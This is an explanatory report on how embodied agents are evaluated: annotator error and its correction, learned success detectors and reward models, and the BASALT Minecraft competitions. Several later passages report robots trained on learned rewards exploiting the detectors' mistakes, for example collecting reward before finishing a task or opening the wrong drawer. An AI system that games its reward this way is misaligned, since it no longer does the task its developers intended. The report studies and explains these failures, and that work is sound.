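Noise limits the correlation that even a perfect substitute could reach. The *reliability* of a measure is the correlation between two independent runs of it on the same agents. If two measures track exactly the same ability, their correlation will be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If live evaluation had a reliability of 0.8 and the suite 0.95 (invented figures), the highest correlation we could expect would be √(0.8 × 0.95), or about 0.87, so 0.81 would be close to the best possible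 result. Developers could also learn little from the remaining gap about which method to believe when the two disagree about a pair of agents.

### What annotators' mistakes do to the scores

The annotators had a balanced accuracy of about 90%. This is the average of their *sensitivity*, the share of true successes they pass, and their *specificity*, the share of true failures they fail. Du and colleagues, who used later verdicts from the suite, put human balanced accuracy on its movement tasks at about 88% and attribute the shortfall from 100% to disagreement between raters.

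In these terms, the relation between true and measured success rates given earlier becomes

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Epidemiologists use the same equation when an imperfect test gives them the wrong number of disease cases (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). The measured difference between two agents equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Sensitivity and specificity add up to twice the balanced accuracy, so at 90% balanced accuracy this factor is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A true difference of 10 points therefore shows up as 8 points, whether the annotators are too strict, too lenient or equally prone to both mistakes. At 88%, it shows up as 7.6 points. At 90%, the team would need about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many videos to detect the smaller difference as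 reliably as the true one.

The level of the scores does depend on how the mistakes divide between the two kinds. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows three groups of annotators who all have a balanced accuracy of 90%.

| Annotators | Observed at a true rate of 20% | Observed at 60% | Observed at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (sensitivity 80%, specificity 100%) | 16% | 48% | 80% |
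| Balanced (90%, 90%) | 26% | 58% | 90% |
| Lenient (100%, 80%) | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Even a perfect agent scores only 80% with the strict group. The balanced group overrates agents that truly succeed less than half the time and underrates those that succeed more often. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula for this turning point, (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity). The paper is about language models that grade answers, but the same algebra applies to people who grade videos. If a judge passes 30% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, the turning point is 75%, so most agents would look better than they are.

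#### Why people scored only 73%

Human players who took over in the same scenarios averaged about 73%. That seems low for tasks like touching a candle with a pillow, so the Interactive Agents Team examined 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures. The player had made a mistake in 59 of them, and the annotator was wrong in the other 41. Some annotators had applied the wording too rigidly. Some instructions were ambiguous, and the player had followed a reasonable reading that differed from the annotator's.

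Annotators' mistakes cannot explain the whole shortfall. If people had truly succeeded every time, the annotators' sensitivity would equal the observed score, 73%. A balanced accuracy of 90% would then require a specificity of 107%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues point out that any observed rate rules out some combinations of error rates, and that an impossible result is a sign that an assumption is wrong.

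The audit allows a better estimate, again calculated here. Annotators marked 27% of human attempts as failures. If the 100 audited cases are typical, 41% of those, or about 11% of all attempts, were really successes, and the remaining 16% were rightly marked as failures. Together with a balanced accuracy of 90%, these figures imply a sensitivity of about 87%, a specificity of about 93% and a true human success rate of about 83%. Annotators' mistakes would then account for roughly 10 of the 27 percentage points between the measured human success rate and 100%, and the players' own mistakes for the rest.

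This estimate is rough because a sample of 100 leaves a margin of about 10 points around the 41%, and annotators may not be equally accurate with videos of people and videos of agents. The audit also checked only attempts marked as failures, so it could not find failures that annotators had mistakenly marked as successes. By the estimate above, these would be only about 1% of human attempts, but the share would be larger for a weak agent because it fails much more often.

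The human baseline is thus lower than the score of about 87% that a perfect player would get from these annotators, because some of the participants' failures came from their own mistakes. An agent that scored 75% would beat the average participant but could still have plenty of room to improve.

#### Correcting the score

When the error rates are known, the equation can be turned round:

true = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

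With a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 93%, an agent that scored 60% on the suite would have a true success rate of (0.60 − 0.07)/0.80, or about 66%. The correction doesn't change the order of the agents as long as the error rates are the same for all of them, but it gives a fairer idea of how far each one is from perfect.

The correction's weakness is that someone has to measure the error rates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Suppose researchers checked the annotators' verdicts on 100 true successes and 100 true failures and found the rates above. The corrected score of 66% would then have a margin of roughly 7 points, even with 1,600 videos that count as independent. With exactly known error rates, the margin would be 3 points. Beyond a certain number of videos, checking the annotators reduces the margin more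 than showing them further videos. Lee and colleagues also show that the best split between checked successes and checked failures is usually uneven, and suggest starting with about ten of each to find out which kind of error deserves more attention.

When error rates differ between groups, epidemiologists can estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each, as Edwards and colleagues describe. Doing this for the suite would require a separate audit for each agent, which would use up some of the time the suite saves.

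The word "true" is also a problem. Du and colleagues settled disagreements between raters by majority vote, so a rater's accuracy is how often he or she agrees with the majority. If most annotators misread "right of" in the candle instruction, the one annotator who understood the setter counts as mistaken, because nobody asks the setter, who alone could say which candle was meant.

### Questions answered without looking

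An agent that received the words but no picture did well on the suite's questions, so it must have relied on what people usually answer. A blind agent had already reached 56% on yes-or-no questions in the scripted tasks. Questions from real people can also be predictable, because people tend to ask about things that are there.

Running each scenario ten times doesn't protect against this. When the answer is yes, an agent that always says "yes" is right all ten times, and its record in that scenario is identical to that of an agent that looked before answering. The annotators aren't at fault, since the answer is correct.

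The result makes a single overall score hard to interpret. A score of 60% on instructions to move things would be far more impressive than 60% on questions, because an agent that cannot see has little chance of finding the pillow. Reporting the two separately, with the blind agent's score beside each, makes the scores easier to interpret. A more thorough remedy would be to ask the same question in two rooms where the answers differ, so that a fixed guess could be right in only one.

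### A setter who cannot reply, and rooms that must be restored

The setter says nothing after the takeover point because, as in the 2020 replays, a recorded setter cannot react to the agent. This hardly matters for an instruction like the one about the candle, but it matters a great deal when the agent sensibly asks "which candle?", gets no answer, and must guess or fail. An agent that guesses immediately loses nothing, so the suite gives developers no reason to build agents that ask.

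The setter in a replayed situation also cannot correct the agent. In live play, a setter who sees the agent reaching for the yellow candle can say "no, the other one", and the agent may satisfy the setter by then picking the right candle. On the suite, an agent that misunderstands an instruction usually does not recover. Live users can therefore judge, among other things, how well an agent responds to correction, which the suite cannot measure however accurate its annotators are.

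The Interactive Agents Team acknowledged this limit when they used replayed setters to train agents later in 2022, and added that replay confines the agent to situations already in the recordings. They defended replay as a useful starting point because agents trained this way did better with live people. They had also taken a first step towards training a model to play the setter and respond to what the agent does. Such a model would bring back a form of the problem the suite was designed to remove, because agents would again hear different things from their setters. The model's mistakes would also become part of the test.

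The suite also depends on restoring each situation exactly. In DeepMind's Playhouse, the simulator can recreate the rooms and repeat every recorded action. Many commercial games don't allow such control, and a robot in a real kitchen allows even less. The Interactive Agents Team acknowledged the difficulty for robotics, where someone would have to put every object back by hand. Developers could use situations that are merely similar, but they would lose some of the control that made the comparison fair. The team hoped other researchers would adopt the method and the system's design, which can be applied to new recordings from other worlds.

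Human annotators were the remaining cost, so the researchers looked for a way to replace them. Early experiments suggested that a model might be able to mark the continuations automatically, and the suite had already produced many thousands of marked videos that such a model could learn from.

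## Learned success detectors in the Playhouse and after

DeepMind used its 2020 evaluation models only to grade agents. In 2022 the Interactive Agents Team trained an agent on a model's judgements, so the model's mistakes could affect the agent's behaviour.

### Marking moments of progress

The team recorded people giving instructions to a solver, which was either another person, an imitation-trained agent, or an agent whose controls a second person could take over when it was failing. Annotators browsed the videos from the solver's viewpoint and marked individual moments as positive when the solver completed the instruction or came closer to completing it, and as negative when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant.

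If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, the solver earned positive marks for picking up the duck and for entering the bedroom, and negative marks for picking up something else or for knocking over other objects. The scripted lifting rules did not account for knocked-over objects. A relevant question, such as "The white or the red one?", also counted as progress, although asking earns no credit in the test suite.

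Annotators placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one annotator, so the team relied on the volume of data to average out individual carelessness.

The Playhouse team compared different moments within the same episode. Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, but the team thought two Playhouse episodes would be too different to compare in this way. Episodes have different rooms, requests and conversations, and even those that start identically soon diverge.

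### A preference model over time

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each option a number called its *utility*, U. The probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two utilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In the team's version, called *Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry*, the two options are the same episode up to an earlier time t₁ and up to a later time t₂. A network takes in all the images and dialogue up to a given time and outputs a utility, written U₁ or U₂ for short. The quantity that training lowers depends on the marks between the two times:

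| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(U₂ − U₁) |
| Only negative | −ln σ(U₁ − U₂) |
| None | C(U₂ − U₁)², where C is a constant |

The loss is about 0.13 if the utility rises by 2 across a positive mark and about 2.13 if it falls by 2, so training pushes the utility up wherever annotators saw progress. The squared term keeps the utility roughly level when nothing notable happens. The team skipped pairs of times that had both positive and negative marks between them.

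The network shared the agent's basic design and started from the agent's trained weights. In about a third of the training episodes, the researchers created an artificial failure by swapping in another episode's instruction or another solver's words.

The agent's reward at each step was the change in utility,

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ),

where U(xₜ) is the utility of the episode up to time t. Over a whole episode these rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting utility. An agent that keeps picking up a duck and dropping it therefore gains little, as long as each drop takes the utility back to where it was. A fixed bonus for every pick-up would have encouraged the loop. The cancellation is not exact in practice, because training gave rewards 4% less weight for each step of delay.

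The researchers also tried a model that predicted the marks directly, and used its predictions as rewards. Agents trained this way beat the imitation agent but did significantly worse than agents trained on changes in utility.

During reinforcement learning, the agent acted in replays of recorded setters and continued imitation training, which probably discouraged behaviour that no person would show. The team acknowledged one weakness, that annotators tend to judge what is happening at the moment. An agent might therefore avoid a step that usually earns a negative mark, such as taking a book off the shelf, even when it needs to make room for the duck.

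### Results with people

With live setters, the new agent succeeded 89% of the time. The Interactive Agents Team report this as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse.

Annotators scored the new agent significantly higher than the imitation agent on the later version of the test suite, which has 162 deliberately hard scenarios. The new agent also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. The gains were larger for physical tasks than for questions.

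On the scripted task of putting one object next to another, the success rate roughly doubled. A program scored this task, and the agent had never received its scores as a reward, so the result is independent evidence that the agent had not just become better at pleasing people who judged like the annotators. The modelled reward also rose about as much on new episodes as on training episodes, which shows that the agent hadn't memorised particular episodes. This is weaker evidence, because the same reward model scored both sets and would have made the same mistakes on both.

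In one experiment, the suite showed a difference between agents that live evaluation did not. The team trained some agents with a model, instead of a replayed person, as the setter. Live users scored these agents about as highly as those trained on replays, but the agents trained with a model setter did significantly worse on the 162 hard scenarios. Both kinds did equally well on the easier scenarios of the original suite.

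This kind of reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what annotators have already judged, so it needs new annotations as the agent changes. The team tested this cycle of updates on requests to build towers. They collected 55,000 episodes, trained a reward model and an agent, then collected 66,000 more episodes with the new agent and repeated the training. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people on a test suite made for this task.

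### Exact rewards for six tasks

The team also used reinforcement learning to train agents on the six scripted tasks, with the programs' evaluations as the reward. These agents did well on those tasks but scored poorly on the 162 scenarios from human play.

The scenarios include "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom" and "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object". An agent that has practised only "Lift an X" and "Put an X near a Y" has never had to work out that the flying object is a toy aeroplane or that people sit on a chair. Other scenarios ask for a triangle of books or a tower of soap, which none of the six programs covers. The team says the agents presumably could not generalise to the variety of human requests.

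People preferred the agent trained with the learned reward model, even though that model made many mistakes and the scripted reward made none by the programs' criteria. For an agent that has to deal with people, a rough judgement of almost any request was more useful than a perfect judgement of only six. The comparison does not isolate the effect of exactness, however, because the agents trained with the scripted reward practised on template instructions, while the others practised on recorded human requests. An exact reward for all the recorded requests might have worked even better than the learned one, but nobody knows how to write it.

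The result is also a reason to trust the scripted tasks less as a test of agents trained on them. The tasks' rank correlation with live evaluation, 0.64, was measured mostly on imitation-trained agents that had never been rewarded for completing them. When an agent trains on the tasks, its score can rise without a matching improvement on other requests. A developer who looked only at the six tasks would have given high ratings to the agents trained with scripted rewards.

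### Success as a question about a video

Du and colleagues used marked videos from the suite to adapt Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They framed each verdict as a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", which the model answered from eight frames covering about seven seconds.

An episode counted as a success if the model classified any of its clips as successful. This allows for tasks that finish early, but each additional clip is another chance to pass a failed episode by mistake. If the model wrongly passed 5% of failed clips, and its errors were independent, it would pass 14% of failed episodes with three clips.

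The table gives balanced accuracy on movement tasks in the Playhouse. The purpose-built detector was similar in design to the 2020 evaluation models.

| Test videos | Flamingo | Purpose-built detector |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes, similar to the training data | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| New agents on known tasks | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New agents on new tasks | 59.3% | 49.9% |

Both detectors came close to the human figure of about 88% when only the agent was new. The purpose-built detector fell to chance on new tasks, which used words or arrangements that the training data lacked, such as the verb "hit" or a square when the data had only arcs and triangles. Flamingo did better, at 59.3%, but at that level a true difference of ten points between two agents would appear as less than two points. Developers could use such a detector to compare new agents on familiar requests, but would still need people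 to judge new kinds of request.

Du and colleagues also tested detectors on a robot arm that inserted gears into a basket or removed them. Purpose-built detectors, one for each of six tasks, scored 97% to 99%, while Flamingo scored 94% to 96% on insertion and 82% to 87% on removal. These scores are inflated because the test set included the training episodes. When the researchers switched to a camera behind the basket, the purpose-built detectors fell to between 51% and 86%, while Flamingo stayed between 76% and 91%. Putting extra objects in the basket lowered Flamingo's scores by at most 4.5 points, but lowered the score of one purpose-built detector by 27.

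The hardest test used first-person videos of people doing chores such as washing dishes. Flamingo reached 99% on the training videos but only 62% on new ones. Without any training on these videos, it scored 50%, no better than guessing.

### Turning similarity into a reward

Du and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of judged episodes. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) tried to do without them by using CLIP, a type of model trained on pictures and captions from outside the game. CLIP turns a picture o into a list of numbers f(o) and a text l into another list g(l), and the two lists are similar when the text fits the picture. MineCLIP, a version adapted to Minecraft videos, had already provided extra rewards there.

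Similarity alone does not say whether an agent has succeeded, because there is no natural point at which a picture becomes similar enough. Baumli and colleagues therefore compared the requested goal with other goals that were possible in the same environment:

p = exp(f(o)·g(l)/τ) / Σ exp(f(o)·g(l′)/τ).

The sum covers the requested goal and the alternatives l′, and τ controls how strongly small differences count. If p exceeds a threshold β, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise the reward is 0.

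Suppose the picture has a similarity of 0.30 with "lift the duck", 0.25 with "lift the drum" and 0.20 with "lift the train". With τ = 0.02, p is about 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.9. Adding "lift the swan", with a similarity of 0.29, to the list lowers p to about 0.59, and the same picture fails. Whether the picture passes therefore depends on which alternatives the researchers choose.

Baumli and colleagues trained agents from scratch on these rewards in the Playhouse, where they had to find, lift or place objects, and on a simulated Android phone, where they had to open apps. The simulator's true reward, which was hidden from the agents during training, rose along with the learned reward. A steady gap remained between the two, but the true reward did not fall as the learned reward kept rising, at least within the training budget. Larger CLIP models, up to 1.4 billion parameters,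 detected success more accurately and produced better agents.

Wording also mattered. In the Android tasks, "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because captions usually describe pictures rather than give commands. The experiment covered only goals that the simulator could check, so it provides little evidence about requests that can't be checked that way.

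### Detectors on robots in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on success detection concerns robots, and the accuracy figures vary greatly with the test. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes of one robot model. The detector takes about a quarter of a second per episode and costs $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, not counting video processing and serving. At that price, the 1,600 verdicts of the original Playhouse suite would cost about 30 cents.

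In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 other detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 independent sources. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. Detectors did well when they could judge success by which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on whether two parts had made contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to predict success, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the video to the region where the outcome was decided raised the best model's score by about two points.

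In the yes-or-no tests of Navasardyan and colleagues, all five detectors specially trained to spot robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest. One of the five was RoboReward-8B, from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026). That paper's two models rank first and fourth among 22 on its own test, in which models rate progress from 1 to 5. But RoboReward-8B averaged only 62% in the yes-or-no tests, and even on clips from the RoboReward collection it scored 71%, against 86% for Gemini 3 Flash.

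Google's specialised robotics models have improved, but finer judgements remain difficult. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model identifies the moment of a critical event with 91.3% accuracy, but places a video frame in the correct one of five progress bands only 57.4% of the time. The model now detects success from continuous video, so it can catch a spill or slip that a final snapshot might miss.

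### What training does to a detector's mistakes

More accurate reward models generally produce better agents. In three simulated robot tasks from the RoboReward work, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robot controller trained with it. On real robots, rewards from their model gave better results than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but worse results than human rewards.

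Average accuracy can still be a poor guide, because false successes and false failures affect training differently. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to reward a simulated robot for fitting a nut onto a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often gave the reward too early, so the robot could collect it without finishing.

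The researchers then had a second model use a few recorded demonstrations to rewrite the instruction until the first model made fewer such mistakes. On a task of moving a can, false successes fell from 26.1% to zero on those demonstrations, but the model missed 31.2% of the real successes. Although its balanced accuracy fell from about 87% to 84%, the robot trained on it did better, because missed successes slow learning, whereas false successes teach the wrong behaviour.

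Some of the rewritten instructions no longer described the scene correctly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceived it as red. The wording improved this model's scores, but a person reading it would look for the wrong stick.

The same problem arises with general models across a wide range of tasks. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (*SOLE-R1*, 2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random behaviour and using only rewards from a model. Robots reached 50% success on 7 tasks with rewards from GPT-5 and on 5 with rewards from Gemini. In most failures, the model predicted high progress but true success was low. With rewards from SOLE-R1, which the team trained partly on videos of flawed attempts, robots reached 50% success on 24 tasks. When the team trained a version only on expert videos and simple reversals of them, robots exploited its mistakes much more often.

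#### When success and a specific failure rise together

Training with a learned reward can increase both a robot's successes and a particular kind of failure, which is easier to miss than a robot that never succeeds. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but cases in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed the task rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's true reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

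Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. However, it scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this problem because most failures were attempts in which little happened, and these were easy to recognise.

A standard result about reinforcement learning explains why both outcomes grew. If training maximises the average reward but penalises distance from the original behaviour with strength β, the best new behaviour gives each episode τ the probability

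π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β),

where π₀ is its original probability and r its reward. When β is large, so that training changes the behaviour only slightly, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. It does not have to score higher than success.

Before training, successes made up 17% of episodes and had an average score of 0.64. Wrong-drawer failures made up 14% and averaged 0.61, while the average across all episodes was 0.32. If every episode of a given type had that type's average score, the formula with β = 0.5 would raise successes to 30% of episodes and wrong-drawer failures to 23%. After training, the measured rates were about 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer failures.

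The problem carried over to a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of attempts. In a simulated stacking task, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three block arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training raised the share of wrong blocks stacked from 20% to 69%, while it eliminated the mistake in the other two.

Their rule gives developers a check to run before training. Developers let the untrained agent make a few hundred attempts, label the wrong-object failures, and see whether the reward model scores these above competing attempts. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine cases, although the researchers made two of them only after training. The Playhouse annotators had partly protected against this failure by marking down solvers who picked up the wrong object. Baumli and colleagues' method listed the other objects as alternative goals,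 which may have had a similar effect.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they copied the scene, put every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, and had Robometer score pictures of the altered copy. The robot no longer got any reward for opening the wrong drawer, and the increase in such failures almost disappeared. But the altered pictures also hide any damage to objects the instruction doesn't name. A robot that lifted the right cup and knocked over the one beside it would get the same reward as one that lifted the cup cleanly.

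## BASALT: Minecraft tasks defined by a sentence and ranked by people

BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. For the MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022, the organisers described four Minecraft tasks in ordinary language and deliberately supplied no reward function. Judges watched two agents attempt the same task and said which had done better, whereas annotators for the Playhouse test suite marked one video at a time as a success or a failure.

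Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) note in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, their proposal for the first competition, that researchers usually test methods of learning from human feedback in games with a reward hidden from the agent. Such games can reveal the goal without any feedback. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so even agents driven purely by curiosity score well. But Minecraft players pursue so many different aims that surviving reveals little about whether to build a house or look for a cave.

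Teams trained a separate agent for each task, so the agents did not have to read the task descriptions, which were for the teams and the judges. BASALT therefore tests whether developers can get an agent to do what a sentence means, but it provides no evidence that the agents can follow written instructions.

### Four tasks and their conditions

The table uses the 2022 descriptions from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the retrospective on the second competition.

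| Task | What the agent has to do | Conditions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Look around for a cave and end the episode inside it | No digging down from the surface | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then move and "take a scenic picture" of it | The view when the agent ends the episode is the picture | 5 minutes |
| Pen animals | Build a pen next to a village house, holding at least two animals of one kind | No other kind of animal, at least one gate, no harm to the village | 5 minutes |
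| Build a house | Build a house in the style of the village and in a suitable place, then turn slowly to show all of it | No harm to the village | 12 minutes |

A program could count the animals in a pen, but it would be hard to write one that judges whether something is "beautiful" or whether a house fits a village's style, especially since the organisers preferred slight deviations to an exact copy of a neighbouring house. The two village tasks also cover side effects, because harm to the village includes taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers.

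In 2021, agents took the picture by throwing a snowball, which ended the episode. In 2022 they pressed the Escape key instead, but the judging page still mentioned the snowball. A judge who took this literally might have concluded that an agent had taken no picture. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), a paper on the competition's data, reproduces the page.

### From comparisons to ratings

For each comparison, the organisers chose a task and two agents and showed a judge a video of each agent in the same Minecraft world. The judge picked the left player, the right player or a draw. The organisers turned these answers into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006 and that Microsoft uses for online games.

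TrueSkill represents the skill of agent A by a bell curve with mean μ_A, which is the rating, and standard deviation s_A, which is the uncertainty about it. Luck in a single match adds a further spread, β, to each agent's performance. The agent with the higher performance wins, so

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/c), where c = √(2β² + s_A² + s_B²)

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The Bradley-Terry model, which the Playhouse team adapted for their reward model, also depends on the difference between two numbers, but it does not keep track of uncertainty.

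If A wins, its rating rises by (s_A²/c)·v and B's falls by (s_B²/c)·v. Here v = φ(t)/Φ(t), where t is the value of (μ_A − μ_B)/c before the match and φ is the height of the bell curve. A more surprising win gives a larger v.

Suppose two new agents, A and B, both have TrueSkill's default starting values, a rating of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33, with β = 4.17. The formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. If A wins, A's rating rises to 29.2, B's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. A now has a predicted 76% chance of winning a rematch. A second win would add only 1.8 points to A's rating, but a loss would subtract 5.7.

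TrueSkill treats a match as a draw if the two performances are within a margin ε of each other. A's chance of winning is then Φ((μ_A − μ_B − ε)/c). A draw between agents with unequal ratings brings their ratings closer together.

The organisers computed separate ratings for each task and then normalised them. An agent with rating x received the score (x − m)/max(S, 1), where m and S are the mean and standard deviation of the agents' ratings on that task. An agent's overall score was its average over the four tasks. Without the minimum of 1 in the denominator, tiny rating differences on a task that every agent failed in the same way could have decided the competition.

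The published 2021 scores for caves, pens and houses all have a standard deviation below 1, so this minimum applied and the scores are differences in TrueSkill points. On the house task, the best and worst entries were only 0.30 points apart. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the typical uncertainty of a single rating as about 0.7. If the organisers used the standard value of β, the best house entry would have beaten the worst about 52% of the time, ignoring draws.

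#### What a rating leaves out

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding ten points to every agent's rating would not change its predictions. Readers therefore cannot tell from the ratings whether any agent finished the task. Two groups of agents could have the same ratings even if the best agent in the first group finds a cave in one of ten attempts and the best agent in the second finds one in nine of ten attempts.

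A win in these comparisons doesn't show that an agent completed the task. In 2022, one judge preferred a waterfall agent that "didn't finish the tasks" but seemed able to navigate, because the other agent could not climb the mountain. The judge chose the better attempt, but TrueSkill records the same win as it would for a perfect waterfall. Similarly, a draw can mean that both agents built equally good houses or that neither built anything.

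For the same reason, Shah and colleagues warn that scores from different years are not comparable. A score of 0.7 in 2021 was measured against different competitors than the same score in 2022.

Milani and colleagues chose relative ratings because they thought partly completed tasks were hard to score consistently on their own. A judge may not know whether a half-built animal pen deserves three points or five, but can usually say whether it is better than no pen.

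### The results of both years

In 2021, ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The organisers also provided a simple *baseline* agent, trained by behavioural cloning.

| 2021 task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
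| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task and was close to average on the other three. Shah and colleagues thought the top three might well change order if the judging were repeated. The leaderboard did not include human players, but the organisers said that even the agents best at finding caves succeeded far less often than people.

The baseline had learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually did not make one. Placing water, like grasping an object in the Playhouse, is a rare action that success depends on, which is presumably why behavioral cloning did not learn it.

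The second competition attracted 63 teams, up from 37. Teams could start from VPT (Video PreTraining), an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from videos and could already move around the world. The organisers also tested the tasks with two expert players and an agent that acted at random.

The winner, GoUp, averaged 0.73, followed by UniTeam with 0.13 and voggite with 0.06. The new baseline, a version of VPT that the organisers had trained further on recordings of the tasks, scored −0.32, and the random agent scored −1.35. The two people scored 2.17 and 2.43, so GoUp was closer to the baseline than to either person. It came closest to people on the waterfall task, with 1.21 against 1.94 for the lower-scoring person, and was furthest behind on the animal pen, with 0.28 against 2.46.

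### Hand-written rules in the winning entries

Both winners relied on code written for these tasks. KAIROS had people label about 82,000 images to train a network to recognise caves, animals, water and other features. A hand-designed program used the network's output to switch between behaviours. The agent learned to walk around from recordings, but in the cave task a script threw the snowball as soon as the network gave a high probability that the agent was in a cave. GoUp used similar recognisers in 2022, and for the house task it built pillars, walls and doors with fixed sequences of actions.

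Other leading entries relied more on learning and less on scripts. Obsidian used the same imitation method for all four tasks. UniTeam's agent searched the human recordings for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the person did next. NotYourRL trained a reward model that predicted which of two clips was better with over 80% accuracy, but the rewards did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left them out of its entry. To save time, the team had generated the preferences by rule instead of asking people. For example, a clip of a person always ranked above a clip of an agent. The team suspected this taught the model too little about the task.

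The rules allowed hand-written code. Shah and colleagues called this approach "no-holds-barred" in their 2021 proposal, on the grounds that the real world does not restrict how developers build a system. Teams were not allowed to extract hidden information from the game, such as whether the agent was in a village, and the organisers retrained the leading entries to check that they followed the rules. The organisers hoped that requiring four different tasks would encourage general methods, but GoUp handled all four by dividing each into the same stages of walking, searching for a target and acting on it.

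GoUp's first place is weak evidence of progress in learning from human feedback, which was the aim of the competition, because a script for building houses is little use for other tasks, such as building a bridge. The scripting doesn't matter if the score is only meant to measure whether an agent built a house.

The organisers acknowledged this tension in 2022 and tried to ease it with separate prizes for interesting research. One went to KAIROS, a team that had replaced its hand-designed system with a method that learned from demonstrations and from people's preferences between videos. KAIROS scored −0.36, slightly below the baseline.

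### What the judges answered

About eight contractors judged the final round in 2021. For 2022, the organisers hired 65 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and justify every choice in at least 100 characters. Each comparison took them about five minutes. The judging cost $14,849 in total, or just under $5 for each of the 3,049 valid answers.

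Before choosing a winner, the judges answered *direct questions* about whether each player had achieved something specific and *comparative questions* about which player had done better in some respect.

| Task | Direct questions | Examples of comparative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Did the player find and enter a cave? | Which player searched better, and which was better at noticing caves? |
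| Waterfall | Did the player create one, and end the video looking at it? | Which chose a better location, and which took a better picture? |
| Pen | Six questions, covering the enclosure, animals, gate, location and harm to the village | Which searched more effectively for animals? |
| House | Did the player harm the village? | Which structure was most like a house, and which matched the village's style better? |

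The direct questions partly make up for what ratings leave out, because they record whether an agent made a waterfall, regardless of what its opponent did. The house task has no such question about the house itself, so a judge could say which of two structures looked more like a house but not whether either was a house.

Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check the answers. That agent should do badly on every question except the one about harm, because an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages a village. An evaluation that weighted avoiding harm heavily would therefore favour inactivity.

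#### How far the judges agreed

Neither the two retrospectives nor the paper on the data reports how often two judges agreed on the same pair of videos. The available evidence is indirect. The organisers discarded 417 answers from 2022 as low-quality, about 12% of the total. In the remaining answers, judges declared a draw 28% of the time for caves, 31% for waterfalls, and 44% each for pens and houses.

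In 2021, 80% of answers were draws. The organisers say the change from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers may explain the fall. The two experts and the random agent probably also contributed, because they are easy to tell apart from the other players.

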